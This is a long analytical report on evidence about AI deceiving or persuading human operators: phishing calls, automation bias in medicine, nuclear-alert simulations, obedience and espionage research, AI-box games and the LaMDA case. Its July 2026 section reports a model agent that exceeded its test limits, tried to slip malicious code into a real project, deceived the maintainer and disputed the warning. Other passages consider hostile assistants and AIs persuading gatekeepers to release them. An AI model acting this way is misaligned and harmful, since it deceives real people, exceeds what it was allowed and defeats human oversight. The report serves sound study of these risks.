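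The researchers divided participants into four groups and told each group a different amount about the risk of such calls. Overall, 52% of participants disclosed the information. The rate was 77% among those who received no warning and 33% among those who received the strongest one.

Warnings made far more difference here than training did in the workplace experiments, perhaps because the participants had just read them. The participants may also have guessed that the call was a test of whether they would heed the warning. An operator at work might have taken her last security course ten months ago and be thinking about something else when the phone rings.

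Figueiredo and colleagues caution that their results can't be applied directly to real life. Participants had no real employer or secret to protect, and some may have cooperated with the caller because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether the AI was better or worse than a human fraudster. It does show that an AI could already hold a deceptive conversation by voice in 2024, and that a third of participants disclosed the information even after a strong warning.

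### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well seven AI models could attack simulated computer networks. The models worked as agents, carrying out a long task step by step by themselves. During one run, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, a piece of software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It tried to deceive the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

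AISI ran the test 122 times and found 19 actions, across ten of those runs, that went beyond what the test allowed. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most as part of a single line of activity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it appear to the model that it could not complete the task within its limits. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 also exceeded its limits in some runs where it had everything it needed.

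Reuters (2026) later identified the person who first spotted the malicious code as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. He had no role in the project and had been looking for software to work on after failing to get an internship. He posted a public warning, and the agent disputed it. He told Reuters that its replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He then asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check the code, and it confirmed his suspicions. The project's creator eventually agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons".

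The maintainer had some of the same protection as Rank and Jacobson's nurses, because he or she understood the subject of the request and somebody else could give an opinion on it. The public could also read the code, and nobody had to decide within minutes. No outsider would be there to inspect an instruction telephoned to a control room at night, so the operator would need a colleague or a procedure to do what Demir did. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

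We can learn almost nothing from one refusal about how often such attempts would succeed. Even if half of them worked, the first would have an even chance of failing. The maintainer also wasn't a randomly chosen professional, since the agent picked the project. The incident does show that a model can try to deceive a real person to finish a task without anyone suggesting the deception.

AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in a simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies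 behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Anthropic itself considered the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

These findings show what models will attempt but don't measure how easily people are deceived. They weaken the comforting explanation that the agent would have stopped if it had identified the maintainer as a real person.

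Similar attempts could have gone unnoticed before, especially if they worked. AISI keeps records of what its test agents did, so it has a better chance of finding such attempts than an organisation that sees only the messages it receives. By August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

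The maintainer did not run any critical infrastructure, and accepting the code would not have given the agent control of a plant. But malicious code in a widely used program can reach everyone who installs it. Reuters gives the example of SolarWinds, a 2020 attack in which Russian spies gained access to US government networks through tampered software. An operator might therefore follow every rule about unexpected callers and still install a harmful update, unaware that someone had deceived one of the software's developers.

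Demir settled his doubts by asking a chatbot from the same company as the model he was arguing with. The chatbot was right, but he would have had much more trouble if it had told him the code was safe.

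## Professionals who accept wrong advice from AI

An operator who relies on an AI tool can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a bad recommendation, for example by silencing a working alarm because the tool wrongly reports that the alarm is faulty. An error of omission is missing a real problem because the tool didn't flag it. Automation bias, which means checking a machine's output too little, can cause both.

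*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes automation bias as monitoring a system less than its accuracy and the importance of the task warrant. By that definition, accepting one wrong answer doesn't prove bias, because someone who sensibly follows a tool that is right 99 times in 100 will still be wrong once. Most experiments only count how often people accept wrong answers, so they are better evidence of how often bad advice misleads professionals than of whether those professionals were too trusting.

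A persuader has to give someone a reason to change her mind, but an AI tool may only have to display its output, because the operator already trusts it and wants an answer. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the tool displays nothing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military, which explained over-reliance by the way people divide their attention. An operator with forty instruments to watch will probably look less closely at the ones a tool already monitors.

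According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people doing aviation and monitoring tasks made both kinds of error with older automated systems. Much of the research on newer AI comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

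The doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, and it was 18.3 points for the single most likely diagnosis. Flawed recommendations still misled doctors who had been trained, but the trial can't show whether the training helped because it included no untrained doctors.

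These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects someone who reads it. Three of the six cases contained no error, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. If all the harm came from the three cases with errors, scores on those fell by about 28 points.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 10 points, but a study comparing only the two advised groups would find a 25-point difference.

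The best-known experiment with radiologists has the same limitation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for reporting breast scans. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that appeared to be from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

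| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were wrong, but almost none when they were correct. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestions were wrong. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a real product.

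In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested radiologists using a commercial AI tool and mistakes it had really made. Nine radiologists examined 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's blood vessels) twice, once with the tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose the scans so that the tool raised a false alarm in half of them.

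The tool wrongly flagged some places as aneurysms. When the inexperienced radiologists rated those places without the tool, they were certain that there was no aneurysm in 63% of their ratings. With the tool, they were certain in only 23%. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among the moderately experienced, which could have been chance, and stayed at 63% among the very experienced. Each group had only three people, so this is weak evidence that long experience gives full protection, especially given Dratsch and colleagues' findings.

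The tool also helped the inexperienced radiologists find every real aneurysm, compared with 69% without it, so taking it away would have led them to miss some. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up the tool's findings for legal reasons even when they doubted them. An operator might likewise act on advice she doesn't believe if she expects to be blamed for ignoring it.

Whether the advice comes from a machine or a person may not matter much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy under either label. Like Hofling's nurses, who assumed that a doctor must know the right dose, professionals may defer to any source they consider competent.

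### When the assistant explains and defends itself

Older automated tools gave an alarm or a rating. A language model can also give its reasons and answer objections. When it does, automation bias and persuasion overlap, because the user already trusts the assistant and the assistant then gives arguments for its mistake.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations make wrong advice more dangerous. They recruited 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years in medicine, to diagnose 20 cases. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answers, including any mistakes it made, in one of three formats.

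| What GPT-4 provided | How often its diagnosis was right | How often radiologists gave its diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses, briefly justified | 65% (top of the list) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was wrong as well as the diagnosis.

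Step-by-step reasoning also raised overall accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it gave radiologists something to check, while a list of five diagnoses made them less likely to think of a sixth. But GPT-4 was wrong on only five cases in the first format, seven in the second and four in the third. These were not all the same cases, so some of the difference between formats may be due to the cases themselves. Radiologists could also have reached some of the same wrong diagnoses without help.

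Other studies, reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), suggest that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but can reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A radiologist can check the AI's reasoning against the scan, but an operator can't check an explanation of a pressure rise if it relies on data she can't see.

When a user objects to an AI's answer, the AI may defend it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 management consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its answer, GPT-4 produced more statistics in support. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept its conclusion even when that conclusion was wrong. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical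 Tricks* (2026) says the whole study included 244 consultants.

One of the researchers told Walsh that the idea of keeping a human in the loop was "compromised". That goes beyond the evidence in Walsh's account, which describes how GPT-4 replied but doesn't give the number of consultants who gave in. Defending a mistake can also backfire, since people in the paid quiz described earlier seemed to trust Claude less after it confidently argued for an answer they knew was wrong. The researchers' advice to check an AI's output outside the conversation is still sensible, because asking the assistant whether it is right mostly gives it another chance to argue.

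Consultants in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) also did worse when they used GPT-4 on a business problem beyond its abilities. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that they gave the correct recommendation 19 percentage points less often than consultants without it. Their recommendations still scored higher for quality, so a supervisor who judged them by how well they read would have approved more wrong answers.

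### Comparing professionals with the public

Some of these effects look much larger than those on political opinions, where a conversation with a chatbot typically moved people by about 10 to 20 points, but this doesn't show that doctors are easier to persuade than voters. In a political experiment, people usually have an opinion already and the chatbot has to change it. A radiologist opening a new scan has no opinion about it yet and is looking for help. The outcomes also differ. Points on an agreement scale measure how strongly people hold a view, whereas a ten-point drop in accuracy means ten more wrong answers in every hundred.

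The quiz and fund experiments are closer to the studies of professionals, because they also had right and wrong answers.

| People | Situation compared with wrong advice | Fall in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public taking a quiz | No advice | 15 |
| Members of the public choosing a fund | No advice | 29 |
| Consultants solving a business problem | No AI | 19 |
| Doctors diagnosing written cases, half with planted errors | Error-free AI advice | 18 |
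| Very experienced radiologists | Correct suggestions | 37 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Correct suggestions | 60 |

Only the first three rows compare wrong or unreliable advice with no advice, and in those rows the consultants fall between the two groups of ordinary people. This shows that professional training is not enough to keep an AI's mistakes out of people's work. The problems differed in difficulty, though, so the consultants may not have been as easy to mislead as the public.

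### When expertise protects people

Kahn and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to look, gave an answer, and then received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

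In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and performance in practice. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. The adjustment makes it less likely that this difference in skill explains the gap, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that military training caused it. The cadets were also students who faced no consequences for wrong choices, so their results are an imperfect guide to how serving officers would behave.

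The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still being tested. In this experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Trusting a tested tool more seems sensible, but it might make the cadets easier to mislead than people who ignored the label if someone lied about the testing.

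Other evidence suggests that professionals are harder to mislead on familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing something like their real job. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. This is some evidence that doctors don't simply copy what an AI gives them, though the trial didn't test how they would respond to planted errors.

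Expertise helps most when a professional can check the answer. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong answers more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

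The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes professionals more vulnerable to wrong AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, the AI led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above 25%. In another 29, it led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The AI was right in many of the 560 assessments, so a wrong suggestion had a more than 7% chance of misleading an expert.

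The cadets and the pathology experts had both committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and both abandoned correct answers fairly rarely. Their tasks were too different from the mammogram experiment to show that deciding first was the reason, but *Trusting the Tool* cites other research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. Deciding first may also make advice less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that diagnostic suggestions improve doctors' accuracy when they arrive early but help little once a doctor has formed a view.

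### When the tool knows more

In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so on average a radiologist would have done better by always copying it. Deferring to a better-informed tool is often reasonable, which makes its rare errors hard to catch.

Imagine 1,000 questions about a plant, each with two possible answers. The tool is right 99% of the time and the operator, working alone, is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, then

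Tool right, operator wrong: 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.10 = 99 questions

Operator right, tool wrong: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 9 questions

The operator and the tool disagree 108 times, and the tool is right in 99 of those, or 11 out of 12. If the operator always defers to the tool, she makes 10 errors instead of 100. She still has the expertise to answer nine of those 10 questions correctly by herself, but she has learned from experience not to use it.

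She could catch all nine by investigating every disagreement, which would mean 12 investigations for each error found. That would waste time on small decisions but be well worth it for an action that could kill someone. It works only if she forms her own view before she sees the tool's answer, and if her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. When both depend on the same faulty sensor, they will be wrong together and there will be no disagreement to investigate.

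People become less watchful when automation is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore be least prepared for mistakes by the tools that seem safest.

People can also be too distrustful. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Training that only taught operators to doubt their tools would make this kind of accident more likely.

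### Mistakes without a motive

In all these studies of professionals, either researchers planted the errors or the AI made them by accident. No AI was pursuing a goal of its own. GPT-4 defended its recommendations to the consultants, but nothing suggests it was trying to steer the investment to a particular clothing brand. The quiz and fund experiments gave the AI a side to promote, but their targets were members of the public.

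The experiments may understate the danger from a hostile AI assistant, which could choose when to mislead an operator. It could give her good advice for months, then lie about something she couldn't check. It could also write reasoning that held up to inspection, whereas GPT-4's reasoning, which wasn't meant to deceive, sometimes exposed its mistakes to the radiologists.

These studies may also overstate the risk. They count almost any wrong answer as a success, while a hostile AI would need a particular harmful action from a particular person. In one experiment, the radiologists kept following the supposed AI even though 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, but an assistant that was wrong that often at a real plant would probably lose its users' trust within weeks.

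### False alarms in nuclear early warning

Nuclear early warning is the most alarming application of this research. The argument is that a country might use AI to interpret its warning data, and the AI might mistakenly report an attack. Leaders with only minutes to decide might believe the report and could then put their forces on alert or strike first. Keeping a human in charge would offer little protection if that person had come to trust the AI.

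People who make this argument often mention Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. He correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The system was not modern AI, and Petrov did not accept its warning. His case shows that serious false alarms happen and that a human can stop one, but not how often a human would.

Tao tried to test the human part of the argument in an undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. In the experiment, 113 people went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to study 25 warning indicators and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly safe, but the supposed AI reported a 67% chance of a North Korean launch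 and recommended striking.

| Participants' experience of the AI | Launched a strike in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

The percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so a few different decisions would have changed the results considerably. More than two-thirds of the participants had no significant relevant expertise. No group was advised by a human, and Tao acknowledges that a credible human analyst might have swayed people just as much.

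| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| An AI wrongly reports an attack | Analogy with false alarms from older systems such as Petrov's |
| People believe it over other evidence | Tao's experiment with mostly untrained people, and analogy with doctors and cadets |
| Leaders launch or raise the alert | Choices in a survey, where nobody could be killed |
| The other country responds in kind | Reasoning about how states behave, with no experiment |

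Tao thinks the real effect could be smaller or larger. Leaders facing a decision about nuclear war would surely examine the evidence harder than survey participants do, and they may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under far more stress, and a real system might analyse thousands of indicators that nobody could check in time.

A second AI might not be an independent check. Tao gave the same crises to two language models, running each model ten times under each condition. Neither model launched in the last crisis without the AI's assessment. With an assessment from an AI that had a reliable record, GPT-4 launched in four of ten runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. Tao recommends keeping such systems separate so that one model's mistake isn't passed to another as evidence.

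After participants saw the AI fail once, the rate of strikes fell back to about what it was without AI. This is the most useful result for training, and simulated failures would cost little to add. But the participants saw the failure only minutes before the decision that mattered, and an officer might have to remember it after years in which the system had never been wrong.

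## Persuading someone to do what they know is harmful

An operator who silences an alarm because her AI assistant wrongly calls it faulty still thinks she is doing her job. The hardest operator to persuade is one who knows what an action will do and that the rules forbid it.

No published experiment has tested whether an AI can persuade a real operator to do something they know is harmful. The available evidence is indirect and comes from research on obedience, the histories of convicted spies, a role-playing game about a locked-up AI, and the case of an engineer who decided a chatbot was sentient.

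### Why nobody has run the experiment

A realistic test would have to convince an operator that pressing a button would cut off a city's power, and then record whether she pressed it. The researchers would have to disconnect the button secretly, and asking for her informed consent would spoil the test. If she pressed it, she would have to live with knowing that she had been willing to hurt thousands of people, and her employer probably couldn't let her return to the control room.

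Psychologists became wary of such tests after Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s. An experimenter told members of the public to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he got a memory question wrong. The man was working with Milgram and the shocks were fake. According to *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, 65% of participants in the best-known version went all the way to 450 volts. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) describes their discomfort at the man's apparent suffering. Milgram insisted that he had debriefed everyone afterwards, but his records show that he never told some participants that they had hurt nobody.

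Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, wrote that the controversy had made direct studies of this kind impossible, and used a virtual environment instead. Other researchers have found milder versions that ethics committees will accept. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, proposed a design in which volunteers take turns giving and receiving real but only mildly painful shocks, so nobody has to be deceived.

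Research on AI persuasion stays even further from real harm. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI assistant argued that experts had exaggerated the risks in a scenario about a city's flood barriers. The participants, adults recruited online in the UK, did not know the researchers had told the assistant to take this side. The researchers judged the risk to be low because the city, barriers and budget were fictional and the participants knew this. An experiment that ethics committees will approve therefore leaves out the real danger that makes the operator's decision hard.

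### Harm on a machine's orders

Milgram's experiments are the closest experimental evidence on knowingly doing harm, because participants thought they were hurting someone. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum voltage. Obedience depended on the situation, including the experimenter's legitimacy, his distance from the participant, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey.

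*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether people would obey a machine. A humanoid robot gave the orders to 20 people and a professor gave them to another 20. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. The last button stood for 150 volts, a third of Milgram's maximum, because current ethical limits don't allow researchers to use a higher voltage.

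In a group of 20, a result of 18 is consistent with a true rate between about 68% and 99%, so the robot could have been noticeably better or worse than the professor. The robot also followed a script and did not argue with anyone. People may have obeyed it because they trusted the university that put it there.

An operator's situation is different, because her employer, her colleagues and the law all forbid her to cause a blackout. A habit of obedience should therefore protect her against an AI that contacts her from outside. It would protect her much less against an AI that her employer had authorised to give instructions.

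### Why people become spies

Spies have knowingly betrayed a real duty at real risk to themselves, which researchers can't ask anyone to do in the experiments. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, many of whom had security clearances. The table shows their main motives, grouped by when they began.

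| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| A grievance, usually about work | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Wanting to please someone | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion, such as blackmail | 7% | 0% | 0% |

A few others acted mainly for thrills or recognition. Many people had more than one motive. Herbig warns that ranking those motives is subjective, partly because spies tend to justify themselves after they are caught.

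Intelligence writers often sum up the motives for spying as money, ideology, coercion and ego, a list that Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces to a former KGB major, Stanislav Levchenko. In Herbig's data, coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began spying before 1980. Threats may work more often than these figures suggest, because the data would not include anyone who gave in to a threat and was never caught.

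Of the 207 people whose route into espionage Herbig could establish, 120 volunteered without needing to be persuaded. Friends or relatives recruited 30, and foreign intelligence services recruited the other 57, just over a quarter of the total. An AI approaching an operator it had never met would be in the position of the intelligence services. An operator who already wanted to damage her employer would be more like the volunteers, or like the petition signers who agreed with the cause before the AI spoke to them.

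Herbig's statistics cover how long people spied, not how long it took to recruit them, but individual cases suggest how long recruitment can take. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, met Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman secretly working for China, at a party in 2006. Kuo paid for meals and trips to Las Vegas and raised the prospect of a partnership in a consulting firm. A hidden FBI camera later filmed Bergersen sharing a classified report with Kuo for cash and saying he would go to jail if anyone found out. The FBI arrested both men in February 2008, at most a little over two years after they met.

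Bergersen knew he was breaking the law, but Kuo had falsely told him that the information was going to Taiwan. An insider can therefore know that an act is a crime and still be deceived about whom it helps, so the categories of knowing and deceived insiders can overlap.

Kuo worked face to face and spent freely, which would be hard for a chatbot to do. But Herbig also describes Hassan Abujihaad, an American sailor who got to know the publishers of a jihadist website by email after ordering videos from them. A court later convicted him of disclosing classified information about his battle group's movements. Email was apparently enough to sustain the relationship, although Abujihaad had made the first contact and already admired the publishers' cause.

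### How rare betrayal is

In an older study of American spies, Taylor and Snow estimated that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. This is reassuring about how people with a serious duty normally behave, but it doesn't show how often they would refuse a persuader, because most have probably never met one.

Suppose, ignoring volunteers, that exactly one person in 100,000 turns traitor. Either of these could be the reason:

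1 in 1,000 approached × 1 in 100 of those agree = 1 in 100,000

1 in 20,000 approached × 1 in 5 of those agree = 1 in 100,000

If an AI approached everyone and recruited as well as a human recruiter, 1% of people would agree in the first case and 20% in the second. The true figures would probably be lower, because recruiters choose people who seem likely to say yes. People who refused might also report the approach, which would make the next one harder. Even so, spies are rare partly because recruiting them is costly, and AI could lower that cost.

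Sabotage may also be harder to arrange than spying. A spy can copy a document and hope nobody ever notices, and the harm usually happens far away and much later. An operator who blacks out a city will see the effects within minutes, and investigators will start with the people who were on shift. But a saboteur might have to be persuaded only once, while a spy has to keep betraying people for years to be of much use.

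### The AI-box games

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued with people who thought that a very intelligent AI would be safe if its makers kept it on an isolated computer. He thought it would talk someone into letting it out. When they replied that they could always say no, he offered to play the AI.

In the game, one player is the AI and the other is the gatekeeper, who has sole power to release it. They exchange typed messages for at least two hours. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking and can't consult friends. The gatekeeper also can't stall by asking for a week to think, because the AI player can declare that the week has passed.

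The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it doesn't count. This rule makes the game unusually relevant to operators who understand what they are doing.

Yudkowsky promised to pay the gatekeepers in his first two games $10 and $20 for holding out, and both released him. He later played three more games for much larger stakes, winning one and losing two. The gatekeeper who released him in that later series has said that he went into the game intending to be indifferent to the money.

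Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, has also played repeatedly as the AI, and chose some opponents by accepting the highest bids.

| AI player | Money at stake | Games | Gatekeeper released the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | $10 and $20 | 2 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, later games | Much more | 3 | 1 |
| Tuxedage | $300 to play and $750 on a loss, in at least two games | 6 | 3 |

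The gatekeepers held out in both Tuxedage games with known stakes. Yudkowsky did worse when more money was at stake, which fits the earlier cost model, but his five games are too few to establish a pattern. Even if the stakes made no difference, there would be a 30% chance that his three wins included both low-stakes games.

Players on both sides were overconfident. One of the winning gatekeepers had given Tuxedage a 2% chance of success and the other less than 1%, but both said afterwards that they had come close to losing. Tuxedage had estimated a 90% chance of winning one game and an 85% chance of winning the other.

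In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, a software engineer who had been certain of winning describes a similar surprise at giving in after about four hours. No money was at stake, and the two players lived together, so the person playing the AI knew the engineer far better than a stranger would.

### Why the games prove little

Players normally publish only the result. Yudkowsky kept his conversations secret because critics who knew what had persuaded a gatekeeper would say that it wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also means that nobody can check why the gatekeepers gave in. One reader of the engineer's account pointed out that a gatekeeper might have agreed to announce a release so that people would take the dangers of AI more seriously. There is no evidence that this happened. In one of Tuxedage's games, which the gatekeeper won, an earlier opponent read the conversation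 and confirmed that it was genuine.

Many uneventful games may also have gone unreported. Another reader had won as the gatekeeper without writing about it, and wondered how many others had done the same. If AI players won five of 50 games, and all five winners but only five of the 45 losers reported their results, AI players would appear to have won half the time, when the true rate was 10%.

The players aren't typical either. They were curious enough to spend hours on the game, and some paid hundreds of dollars to play. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

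The most serious weakness is that giving in has no bad consequences, so gatekeepers can do it to reward the other player for a clever argument or because they think release would make sense in the story. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* offers a comparison with prison guards, who seldom choose to let prisoners go, even prisoners more intelligent than they are. Guards could lose their jobs and would have to face their colleagues, so they resemble operators more closely than the gatekeepers do.

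Yudkowsky's original claim was about an AI far more capable than any prisoner, so the comparison with prisons doesn't refute it. The games can't confirm it either, because a human played the AI. At most they show that some people who can't imagine giving in will do so within hours when the stakes are low. An operator's certainty that she would refuse is therefore weak evidence that she would, much like the nurses' predictions about their own behavior in the 1960s.

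### An engineer who took a chatbot's side

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, had more to lose than the gatekeepers. In June 2022, Google placed him on leave after he published transcripts of his conversations with it. Later that month, he said that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer and that he had only made the introduction, as Lodewick (2022) reported in *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*.

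According to TechSpot's *Google has fired the AI engineer who said its chatbot is sentient*, Lemoine said a lawyer came to his house, spoke to LaMDA and began making filings on its behalf. He said Google then sent the lawyer a cease-and-desist letter, but Google denied sending one. He also wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and took his concerns to members of the government. Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and fired him.

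Lemoine's job did not stop him from becoming convinced, even though LaMDA was primitive by 2026 standards and there is no sign that anyone designed it to win him over. His motive also looks like the second most common one in Herbig's data, with the chatbot in place of a foreign country. He put its supposed interests ahead of his employer's and accepted the consequences.

But Lemoine thought he was preventing harm, and he acted in public by talking to journalists, a lawyer and officials. Nothing in these reports suggests that he gave LaMDA access to any system or helped it escape Google's control. His case is evidence that someone may break with an employer for the sake of an AI, but it is poor evidence that the same person would hurt other people for one. A single case also can't show how common such loyalty is.

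Feelings for a machine can have little influence when someone with authority gives contrary orders. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* describes an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues that repeated Milgram's procedure with a robot as the victim. Every participant obeyed the experimenter and gave the robot the maximum shock. But they had only just met the robot, whereas an operator might work with the same assistant every day for years. An operator who had become attached to it may be more likely to fail by hesitating to switch it off when ordered to, which they could do without deciding to hurt anyone.

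### Persuasion as a bargain

A persuader might not need affection or clever arguments if it had something to offer. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to convince them it is in their interests, and that the easiest way to do that is to find something that really is and show them true evidence. On this view, people are wrong to think of persuasion as a dark art.

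Any two people have only a limited number of useful deals to make with each other, but a persuader who knows what many people want can arrange trades among them and take a share of the benefit. Binder compares the most powerful persuaders to market makers, the financial firms that buy shares from anyone who wants to sell and sell to anyone who wants to buy, keeping a small margin.

Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson's time as Democratic leader in the US Senate. Seniority largely decided who sat on which committee, so many senators had seats they didn't much want. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as open to trade, persuaded senators to swap, and gained influence over the people he had helped. Many of them disliked and distrusted him, but they took the deals because the deals were good.

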